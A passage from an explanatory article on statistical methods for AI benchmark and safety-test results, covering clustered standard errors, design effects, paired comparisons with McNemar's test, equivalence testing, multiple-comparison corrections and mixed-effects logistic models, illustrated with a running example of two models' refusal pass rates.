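With few runs, the separate priors can also distort the average. For JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which adds half a pass and half a failure to each prompt. This has little effect with 50 runs per prompt. With model A's five runs per prompt, it would add 50 failures to the 50 observed and lower the estimated average from 90% to 83%. The 95% credible interval would lie entirely below 90%. A mixed-effects model avoids this by estimating from the data how much pass rates vary between prompts.

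Because the estimates can be updated after every response, the tester can choose which prompt to run next. Kher and colleagues' method picks the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts exceed the chosen threshold. On two agent benchmarks, this saved 43% to 44% of the runs on average. On JailbreakBench, it saved 54% to 84% with thresholds of 80% or lower, but nothing with a threshold of 95%, because nearly every prompt needed many runs to confirm that it was above the threshold. A tester who chooses prompts this way must average the prompts' pass rates, because pooling the results would give extra weight to prompts that received more runs.

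The method treats the prompts as fixed and independent of each other, so its intervals describe benchmark accuracy. They don't account for the choice of prompts or for the templates.

### The design effect and the clustered standard error

The 20 templates can be handled in the same way as repeated runs. Suppose a cluster contains m results, each with variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of m variances and m(m−1) covariances of ρv each:

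mv + m(m−1)ρv = mv × (1 + (m−1)ρ).

The sum of m independent results, each with variance v, has variance mv. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m−1)ρ. This factor is called the design effect, and its square root multiplies the standard error.

With five runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The standard error rises from 1.34 to 2.75 points, and the margin from 2.6 to 5.4. If the average results of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, a second design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 raises the standard error to 4.08 points and the margin to 8.0. The two design effects multiply to 9.24, so A's 500 results carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. With a sample size of 54, the Wilson interval is 79.2% to 95.5%.

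The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends, needs no separate estimate of the correlation. The analyst subtracts the overall pass rate from every result, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of results, N:

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ over clusters of (sum of differences in the cluster)² ).

The formula adds up the differences from the average within each cluster before squaring, so results that agree produce a larger total. For example, A failed all five runs of prompt 7, and each failure is 0.9 below the average. Adding the five differences and then squaring the sum gives 20.25, while squaring each difference first and then adding gives 4.05. If the results in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard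 error. For A, each cluster should be a whole template with all 25 of its results, which also accounts for the repeated runs.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the factor was 1.88. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, close to the 0.3 assumed for A's templates. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10, so related questions don't always increase the standard error much.

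The right margin for A's 90% also depends on which requests the claim is supposed to cover:

| Claim about model A | What could have been different | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on these 100 prompts | Runs | 1.2 points |
| Pass rate on new variants of the same 20 templates | Runs and variants | 4.5 points |
| Pass rate on requests from new templates | Runs, variants and templates | 8.0 points |

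The margin of 2.6 points, from treating all 500 results as independent, is not correct for any of these claims.

### When there are too few clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate whose precision depends on the number of clusters. If most of A's failures come from two of the 20 templates, those two largely determine the standard error.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals on simulated data. They drew an overall pass rate, then a rate for each cluster that varied around the overall rate, and then the individual results. In small tests, intervals from the clustered standard error contained the true rate too rarely. A Bayesian method that gave each cluster its own pass rate had the right coverage at every size. However, the Bayesian priors matched the distributions used to generate the data, as in their main simulation.

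Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied the problem with a small maths model's real answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates, with many variants of each. Qiu generated 64 answers to each problem, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems with 16 answers per problem. The tests had the same mix of difficulty but came from different numbers of templates. The table shows how much the scores varied between tests and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool. The first kind is calculated as if the problems were independent, and the second uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates.

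| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that ignored the templates were about 13.5 points wide in every row, so the tester could not have spotted the problem from the output. The cluster bootstrap had much better coverage, but it was still too low with 10 templates. It did worse on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. For tests of 40 tasks, its coverage was 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was zero, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

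Results with no failures are a particular problem for safety tests. If A had passed all 500 times, the clustered standard error would be zero and the data would give no estimate of the correlation. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.6% if all results were independent. If results from the same template always passed or failed together, there would be only 20 independent results and the limit would be 15%. Using the design effect of 9.24 from an earlier model gives a rough limit of 5.5%. The developer should state which of these assumptions was used to calculate a claimed limit.

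### Planning a test from earlier results

When there are few clusters, Qiu takes the correlation from earlier results. In the GSM-Symbolic experiment, Qiu estimated a correlation of 0.74 from templates based on 15 of the original maths questions and used it to make predictions for templates based on the other 85. Under the simple design effect, scores from 10 templates with 10 variants each should vary √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times as much as scores from 100 templates. The measured ratio was 3.52.

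The simple formula fell short because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. When a test uses a large part of a limited supply, its average score can't differ much from the average over the whole supply, so the scores from 100 templates varied less than the formula predicts. With a correction for this, the prediction was 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and individual predictions were off by as much as 16%. The correction suits claims about an existing pool of templates, while the simple factor suits claims about templates that nobody has written yet.

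Evaluators often have suitable data already. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the published results of 10 earlier systems to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. The predictions were within 3% of the median for tests that used two or more repositories, and three earlier systems worked nearly as well as ten. The correlation within repositories was only about 0.03, compared with 0.74 for the maths templates, so evaluators shouldn't use a value from one benchmark for another. The correlation also differed between systems on the same benchmark, so a developer should check it again once the new model's results are in.

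Widening the ordinary intervals by the borrowed design effect brought coverage back to 93% to 98% on the maths tests and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository. After the same widening, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10 when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. A safety test that counts a prompt as failed if any of several responses is bad uses the same kind of score, so its intervals need a separate check.

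Some differences between groups of prompts shouldn't widen the interval. Qiu divided another maths benchmark, MATH-500, into groups by subject and difficulty. The design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well when each test used a random selection of groups, but that variation disappeared when every test had the same mix. Similarly, if a refusal test always includes ten prompts from each policy area, the differences between areas don't add sampling error, because the mix is fixed by design.

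The invented tester, who has 20 templates, 5 variants of each and 5 runs per prompt, could double the number of calls to model A in three ways. Ten runs per prompt would reduce the 8.0-point margin by less than 0.1 points. Ten variants per template would reduce it to 7.3 points, and 40 templates would reduce it to 5.7.

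## How can two models tested on the same prompts be compared?

In the first run, model A passed 90 of the 100 prompts and model B passed 86. Because both models answered the same prompts, the tester can also count how often they agreed:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| A fails | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The 4-point gap comes entirely from the ten prompts on which the models disagreed, seven in A's favour and three in B's.

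### Paired differences

A reader who knows only the two totals has to treat them as independent. The variances then add, so if we assume for now that the prompts are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0300² + 0.0347²) = 4.6 percentage points.

A tester who has the full table can subtract B's result from A's on each prompt. The difference is 1 on seven prompts, −1 on three and 0 on the other ninety. Its average is 0.04 and its average square is 0.10, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. The standard error is √(0.0984/100) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.1 to 10.1 points, compared with −5.0 to 13.0 for the unpaired interval.

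The improvement comes from the covariance between the two models' results:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

For pass-fail results, the covariance is the share of prompts that both models pass minus the product of their pass rates, which here is 0.83 − 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.056. The variance is then 0.0900 + 0.1204 − 0.1120 = 0.0984, as before. Miller points out that the randomness in A's runs is independent of the randomness in B's, so the covariance can only come from the prompts. Pairing therefore helps if the models tend to fail on the same prompts, but gains nothing if their failures are unrelated.

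Two models usually tend to pass and fail the same prompts. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to the variance of one model's results. For A and B, these variances are 0.098 and 0.090. When they are this close, pairing about halves the number of prompts needed. The gain is larger for two versions of one model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two versions that each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of questions, where pairing cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth.

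Extra runs per prompt also reduce the standard error of a paired gap more than that of a single pass rate, because pairing removes variation between prompts but not the noise between runs. If B's runs correlate at 0.8, as A's do, noise makes up 43% of the variance of the difference, compared with 20% of the variance of A's pass rate. Five runs per prompt would then reduce the standard error of the gap from 3.1 to 2.5 points. Wang gives a stronger example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

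### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the disagreements, which are the prompts that one model passes and the other fails. If A and B have the same true pass rate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the true pass rates are equal. With ten disagreements, the probability that three or fewer favour a given model is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1,024 = 0.172. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split the other way, gives p = 0.34. The result is not significant, because p is well above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

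This exact version of the test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its error rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A 5% test may wrongly declare a difference up to 5% of the time, but the exact test did so 2.0% of the time on average. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its error rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For A and B, the mid-p value is 0.23 (0.34 − 0.12, calculated before rounding), which is still not significant.

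The exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, because even a 5–0 split has p = 0.06. This matters in small agent tests. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authorization, uses this test to compare conditions on 45 paired scenarios. The smallest gap that could be significant is 6 in 45, or 13 percentage points, and a gap of that size is significant only if every disagreement goes the same way.

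Prompts on which both models agree contribute nothing to the test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to separate the models. This suits a developer who repeatedly checks whether a cheaper version of a model has become worse. But results on the remaining prompts no longer estimate either model's pass rate on the original set.

### Related prompts

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies the test to five pairs of runs for each of 100 programming tasks, but acknowledges that pairs from the same task are not independent. The paper therefore also counts how many tasks improved and how many got worse.

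The tester can calculate an interval by applying the clustered standard error to the paired differences. Suppose the seven prompts that only A passed came from four templates (three from one, two from another and one from each of the other two), and the three that only B passed came from three other templates. A then did better on four templates and B on three. The standard error is 4.1 points instead of 3.1, and the interval runs from −4.1 to 12.1.

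A template that both models always fail adds almost nothing to this standard error, because its differences are all zero. Templates widen the interval for the gap between two models only if they are harder for one model than for the other, so a design effect calculated for a single pass rate may be much too large to use in a comparison.

### Paired intervals in small tests

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired tests of 3 to 100 prompts. They randomly drew a true pass rate for each model and a correlation, which averaged one third and was negative about a fifth of the time. For each prompt, they drew two numbers with that correlation from a bell curve, one per model, and counted a positive number as a pass.

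In small tests, normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true gap much less often than they should have. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both pass rates and the correlation together. It performed well, but the choice of priors favoured it, as in their other simulations. They also accept separate Beta distributions for the two models, which are easier to use but usually give a wider interval because they ignore the pairing.

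The normal interval works worst when the two models never disagree, which often happens in safety tests. The paired standard error is then zero, so the interval has no width. The disagreement rate gives a better bound, because the gap between the models' pass rates can't be larger than it. If the models never disagree on 100 unrelated prompts, the rule of three puts the disagreement rate, and therefore the gap, below about 3 percentage points.

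### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their error bars overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use can miss it. Suppose independent tests give estimates of 80% and 86%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The 95% confidence intervals, 76.1% to 83.9% and 82.1% to 89.9%, overlap. The standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points, so the 6-point difference is 2.1 standard errors and p = 0.03.

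The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both estimates were likely to be far off in opposite directions at once. With these standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 7.8 points, but any gap above 5.5 points is significant. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, correctly states that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but that it can also be significant when they do overlap.

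Narrower error bars can make the overlap check work when the two estimates are independent and have similar standard errors. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study of measures of biological diversity, found that overlap between 84% intervals best reproduces a 5% test. If two models with similar standard errors answered the same prompts and their results had a correlation of 0.5, 67% intervals would be needed instead. The correlation differs from pair to pair, so, as Wang notes, one error bar per model can't in general work for every comparison on a leaderboard. The interval for the difference has to be reported separately.

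### Showing that two models are about equally safe

A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. The data for A and B are compatible with B being 10 points worse. Luettgau and colleagues rightly want a method that can provide evidence of equality, and they propose comparing the models' credible intervals. They judge the models different if the intervals don't overlap, equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, and call the result inconclusive if the intervals partly overlap.

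The last part of this rule fails when data are scarce. Suppose a third model, C, passes 9 of 10 prompts. With a flat prior, its 95% credible interval (the narrowest one, which Luettgau and colleagues use) is about 63% to 99%. Model A's interval, about 83% to 95% from 90 passes in 100, lies entirely inside it. The models therefore count as equivalent under the rule, even though there is a 47% probability that C's true pass rate is more than 5 percentage points below A's. Testing C on fewer prompts widens its interval, which makes it easier for the models to count as equivalent.

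The rule can also miss equivalence when there is plenty of data. If two models pass 90.0% and 90.8% of 10,000 prompts, their intervals partly overlap, so the result is inconclusive under the rule. Even without pairing, though, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0 to 1.6 points, which is strong evidence that the models' pass rates are within 2 points of each other.

In a sounder method, the tester first sets a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, before seeing the results. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that A is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that B is. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. For A and B, that interval is −1.2 to 9.2 points, so with a margin of 5 points, the tester has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

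Often only a difference in one direction matters. If B is a cheaper replacement for A, the buyer wants to know that B isn't much less safe. The upper limit of the same interval shows that B could be up to 9.2 points worse.

Whether two results count as equivalent depends on the chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, allowed a gap of 10 points between languages. Four models had significant differences between languages according to McNemar's test, but these differences were 4.8 points or less, so the models still counted as equivalent across languages. A difference can be both statistically significant and within the margin. In a safety test, however, a 10-point margin would let a model that fails 11% of the time count as equivalent to one that fails 1%.

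An analyst who did not set an equivalence margin in advance may instead report the smallest margin the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and warns that such a figure rules out larger effects but does not establish equivalence. For A and B it would be 9.2 points, which is larger than an analyst would plausibly have chosen beforehand as a negligible gap.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precise numbers to make it cheaper to run) was as good as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also examined 1,707 comparisons from public results and found that the number of questions on which two models disagreed was typically about five times the net gap between their scores. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the models got different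 questions right. Even when two models have convincingly been shown to have equal pass rates, they may therefore fail on different requests, and a buyer who switches models may still need to look for new failures.

To plan an equivalence test, Singh multiplies the disagreement rate by ((1.645 + 0.842)/margin)². With 10% disagreement and a 2-point margin, this gives 1,546 prompts, which is too few for the 80% chance of success Singh intends when the true gap is zero. The formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance, but both succeed together only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the correct number, 2,141 prompts. A buyer who only needs to show that B is at most 2 points worse can use 1,546.

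### How many prompts does a 4-point gap take?

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a gap of a given size. If A's true lead is 4 points and the standard error is 3.1 points, a test with 100 prompts has a power of only 25%, so p = 0.34 is weak evidence against such a lead. In a test this small, an observed gap must exceed about 6 points to be significant. If testers publicise only significant results, they will therefore exaggerate a true gap of 4 points.

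Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(A − B) / gap².

The variance can come from an earlier test. With the values from the running example, a 4-point gap requires:

| Design | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model, one run | 1,033 per model |
| Same prompts, one run | 483 |
| Same prompts, five runs | 318 |
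| Same prompts, five variants per template, one run | 844 |

The five-run design needs 165 fewer prompts but 1,590 calls to each model instead of 483. The design in the last row uses the clustering assumed above and would need 169 templates. Halving the gap to 2 points roughly quadruples every figure.

### Ranking many models

Ten models can be compared in 45 pairs, and some gaps will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations.

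The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which brought the chance of any false positive down to 4%. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, divides the 5% by one fewer for each p-value after that, and stops at the first p-value that isn't significant. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did after correction with either method.

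The correction has to cover every comparison the analyst makes, including those left out of the final report. *evalci* ranked nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and corrected for all 36 pairs, not just the eight pairs ranked next to each other. The gaps in three of those eight pairs were not significant.

The same tests can give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, calculated these ranges for 15 models on MMLU. The models were clearly distinguishable when they treated every answer as a separate piece of evidence, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranges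 overlapped and three models could each have been fourth.

Correcting for multiple comparisons means more prompts are needed. With 15 comparisons, detecting the 4-point gap between A and B would take about 880 prompts instead of 483. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) proposes partial pooling instead, which moves the estimates towards each other rather than widening their intervals. Suppose the true pass rates of many models have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. Partial pooling keeps 2²/(2² + 3²) = 31% of each model's distance from the average, so a model that scored 6 points above average gets an estimate 1.8 points above. Extreme scores are the most likely to be partly due to luck, and they move the furthest, so fewer gaps caused by chance are mistaken for real differences.

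Pooling the AI models' own pass rates removes the need for a correction. Luettgau and colleagues say their approach needs none because a single statistical model estimates everything at once, but that isn't enough by itself. A statistical model that pools only the prompts and gives each AI model a separate, unrestricted effect still needs a correction, and Mandujano Reyes applies one in that case.

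Partial pooling can also make an unsafe model look safer than it is. In the example above, a model that is 12 points less safe than average would typically appear to be only 3.7 points less safe. Using a distribution that allows for outliers reduces this problem, but its shape is hard to estimate from a handful of models. Partial pooling is therefore better suited to ranking many similar models. A developer who claims that one model is safer than each of several rivals should instead correct for the number of rivals. A tester screening for unsafe models may reasonably use neither method at first, since a false alarm leads only to a second test, while an unsafe model that is missed could reach users.

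## What does a mixed-effects logistic model add?

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates how much prompts differ and which ones are hard, whereas clustered standard errors and paired tests only correct the uncertainty of an average. The model is an equation for the pass probability in every cell of the table, so one fit can give pass rates, gaps between models, the difficulty of each prompt and the spread between templates. But the analyst has to make assumptions about how those differences are distributed.

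### Building the equation

The simplest version has one term for each AI model:

log-odds of p(m,i) = a(m).

This treats all prompts as equally hard. The best estimates are just the log-odds of the two pass rates, 2.20 for model A and 1.82 for model B.

The next version adds a prompt effect, u(i), which is positive for easy prompts and negative for hard ones:

log-odds of p(m,i) = a(m) + u(i).

The meaning of a(m) has now changed. It is the log-odds that the model passes a typical prompt, one whose effect is 0.

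Variants of the same template tend to be hard together, so the analyst can add an effect t(k) for template k:

log-odds of p(m,i) = a(m) + t(k) + u(i).

This equation still forces A and B to agree about which prompts are hard. If A's log-odds are 1 higher than B's on one prompt, they are 1 higher on every prompt. Real models have their own weak spots, which a model-by-prompt effect, w(m,i), allows for:

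log-odds of p(m,i) = a(m) + t(k) + u(i) + w(m,i).

The tester needs repeated runs to estimate this last effect well. With one run per prompt, a prompt that suits B can't easily be told apart from a lucky pass. (Item response theory relaxes the same restriction differently, by letting prompts differ in discrimination.)

Leaving out w(m,i) can make a comparison look too certain, because it means treating the gap between A and B as the same on every prompt. With enough runs on the same 100 prompts, the interval for that gap then shrinks almost to nothing. Such a narrow interval would be reasonable for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy, because another 100 prompts might include more that suit B.

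### Fixed and random effects

A mixed-effects model has both fixed and random effects. A fixed effect is a separate number for each category, with no assumption about how the numbers are related. The AI models usually get fixed effects because the tester wants to know about A and B in particular. The analyst treats random effects as draws from a distribution, usually a normal distribution with mean 0, and estimates its standard deviation. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, gives the usual criterion that a factor is random if its levels are a sample from a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalize.

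Whether to treat an effect as fixed or random depends on the claim the researchers want to make. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), several AI models answered the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. The statistical model has fixed effects for the AI models and the questions, and a random effect for each paper. That makes sense if the researchers care about those particular questions but regard the papers as a sample.

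Groups can be crossed or nested. Models and prompts are crossed when every model answers every prompt. Prompts are nested in templates when each prompt belongs to only one template. Longer conversations add more levels of nesting. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions or in distress, has turns nested in conversations and conversations nested in personas. It uses random effects for both conversations and personas, since turns from the same conversation are not independent.

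### Clark's argument for random prompts

The case for treating prompts as random is much older than language models. Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* criticised how psychologists analysed experiments with words. Suppose a psychologist measures how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual analysis averaged each person's reading times for nouns and for verbs, and treated the people as a sample but not the words. With enough people, even a small difference becomes statistically significant, although it may exist only because the chosen verbs happen to be rare, and another 20 verbs might reverse it.

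Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which people respond to words. In extreme cases, analyses that averaged over words or over people produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. An AI tester makes the same mistake by running 100 prompts thousands of times and then making a precise claim about harmful requests in general.

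Raaijmakers and colleagues, whose work Schuurman (2011) summarises, answered Clark by pointing out that experimenters often don't pick words at random for each condition. If they match the words carefully, or use the same words in every condition, most of the bias disappears. Similarly, when A and B answer the same prompts, u(i) appears in both models' log-odds and cancels out of the gap. But matching does not remove w(m,i), so to claim that A is safer on new prompts, we still have to allow for prompts that happen to suit one model.

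Random effects can change the conclusions of a published study. The paper that introduced GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark built from templates, reported that AI models did consistently worse on new variants of 100 questions than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open models, fitting each one's results with a logistic model that had a fixed effect for being a variant and a random effect for each template. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, though the other 12 may still have got worse by an amount too small for this test to detect. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers added a fixed effect for number size, half of the 8 changes were no longer significant.

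### Partial pooling

Model A failed prompt 7 on all five runs. Based on those runs alone, its estimated pass rate is 0%. Partial pooling combines those five runs with the spread of difficulty across the other prompts. If A's log-odds of passing a typical prompt were 3 and the prompt effects had a standard deviation of 2, prompts that A almost always fails would be rare, so the estimate for prompt 7 would rise to 22%.

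A's actual results imply a much larger standard deviation, about 10, because 92 of the 100 prompts gave the same result on every run. With that standard deviation, the estimate for prompt 7 is only about 4%. The data therefore determine how far each prompt's estimate moves towards the average. Unlike separate fixed priors for each prompt, partial pooling also leaves the overall pass rate close to 90%.

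### Fitting the equation

Maximum likelihood picks the values of a(m) and the standard deviations that make the observed table most probable. Nobody observes the prompt effects, so the software averages over them. With prompt effects only, the likelihood for prompt i is

L(i) = ∫ [ Π p(m,i)^y × (1 − p(m,i))^(1−y) ] × f(u) du,

where y is each 0 or 1, the product covers all models and runs on that prompt, and f is the normal distribution of prompt effects. The likelihood of the whole table is the product of L(i) over the prompts. These integrals have no exact formula, so the software approximates them.

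A Bayesian analyst also gives each unknown a prior, then uses a sampling algorithm to draw thousands of plausible sets of values. The spread of the draws gives the credible intervals. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate sequences of draws and check that they agree, since disagreement means the algorithm has not settled. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, uses both methods. It fits its equation for correct judgments by maximum likelihood, then refits it with Bayesian sampling wherever it found no effect.

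### Turning coefficients back into pass rates

The fitted coefficients are log-odds, and converting them to pass rates takes some care. Suppose two models have log-odds of 3 and 2 on a typical prompt, and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 2. The gap is 1.0 on every prompt, but its effect on the pass rate depends on the difficulty:

| Prompt | Safer model | Less safe model | Gap in log-odds |
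|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (effect +2) | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.0 |
| Typical (effect 0) | 95.3% | 88.1% | 1.0 |
| Hard (effect −2) | 73.1% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| Average over all prompts | 87.0% | 77.5% | 0.67 |

The average pass rates are lower than the rates on a typical prompt, because pass rates on hard prompts fall further below the typical rate than those on easy prompts can rise above it. The gap in log-odds between the models also shrinks. A common approximation divides the within-prompt gap by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt effects. For σ = 2, this gives about 0.65, close to the exact 0.67. Both gaps are correct, but the larger one describes the change on a given prompt when the tester switches models, while the smaller one describes the change in the overall pass rate.

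To get the averages in the last row, the analyst draws many prompt effects from the fitted distribution, adds each one to a(m), converts the sums to probabilities and averages them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does this before reporting differences in success rates. This procedure estimates generalized accuracy. To estimate benchmark accuracy, the analyst would use the estimated effects of the actual prompts instead of new draws.

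Other researchers set the random effects to zero, as *It's Complicated* (2026) does in predicting how students fare on programming exercises. The result is a prediction for a typical student on a typical exercise, which can be far from the average. With model A's spread of about 10, the log-odds on a typical prompt would be about 12.5, or roughly four failures in a million runs, although A fails 10% of the time overall. (Five runs per prompt could never confirm such a figure.)

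Readers could easily confuse the two gaps in the results of one safety study. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on general safety. It ran each question three times per condition, using both the ChatGPT website and the API, the interface for programmers. With web search off, the model correctly answered 85.9% of the questions from SafetyBench, the general safety benchmark, on the website and 88.5% through the API. A logistic model with random prompt effects gave an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.92), meaning that the odds of a correct answer to the same question were about half as high on the website as through the API.

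Website responses have roughly half the odds of being correct, not half the probability, although the paper describes them as "roughly half as likely" to be correct. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time through the API, an odds ratio of 0.53 implies 83% on the website. The overall pass rates give an odds ratio of 0.79, and a prompt standard deviation between 4 and 5 would explain the gap between 0.79 and 0.53. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is easier to interpret as a change in the failure rate, which would rise from 1.0% to 1.9%, for example.

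The statistical model has no interface-by-prompt effect, so the interval may also be too narrow for a claim about new questions. The study's data suggest such an effect. On SafetyBench without search, two runs chose different answers 4.3% of the time if both used the API, 8.2% if both used the website, and 10.3% if one used each. If the interfaces had the same answer probabilities on each question, the last figure should be about 6.3%, the average of the other two. Lowering the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question could raise it to at most 8.7%. So some questions probably suited one interface and some the other.

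### NIST's test on 22 models

Keller and colleagues compared mixed-effects models with simpler methods, using simulated data and the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). All three measure capability, and a 1 means a correct answer. The methods may perform differently on refusal tests, where pass rates are often close to 100%.

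In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, the simple average, with a standard error based on the number of questions, gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging several runs of each question narrowed them, and the mixed-effects model narrowed them further. The estimates were similar across methods. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method gave intervals that were much too wide because it treated the fixed questions as a random sample.

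The extra precision probably comes from assuming that difficulty has the same distribution for all 22 AI models, so every model's results help to estimate that distribution. If the assumption is wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. NIST recommends the method only when the equation describes the data well, and notes that the method offers some ways to check this.

The prompt effects showed that chemistry questions were harder for the AI models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the AI models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In a refusal test, the same estimates could help find faulty prompts, such as a harmless request that the tester mislabelled as harmful and that every AI model answers.

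NIST also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. The pass rate fixes the total variance of pass-fail results, so less inconsistency on the same question means larger differences between questions. More runs would help more on the logic task than on the table task, which mainly needs new questions.

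### The three HiBayES examples

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate HiBayES with three examples, which also measure capabilities. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. If coding and reasoning matter equally, this estimate is a better summary than the pooled figure, but so is a simple average of the two percentages.

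Luettgau and colleagues also say that conventional standard errors are too narrow and can lead to overconfidence. Their comparison does not support this, because it sets one standard error beside a 95% credible interval. For the coding questions, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53/1,257) = 1.4 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is therefore 44.2% to 49.8%, and the HiBayES interval is 44% to 49%. For the reasoning questions, both methods give 83% to 85%. The equation in this example has no prompt or template effects, so there is no reason to expect a wider interval from it.

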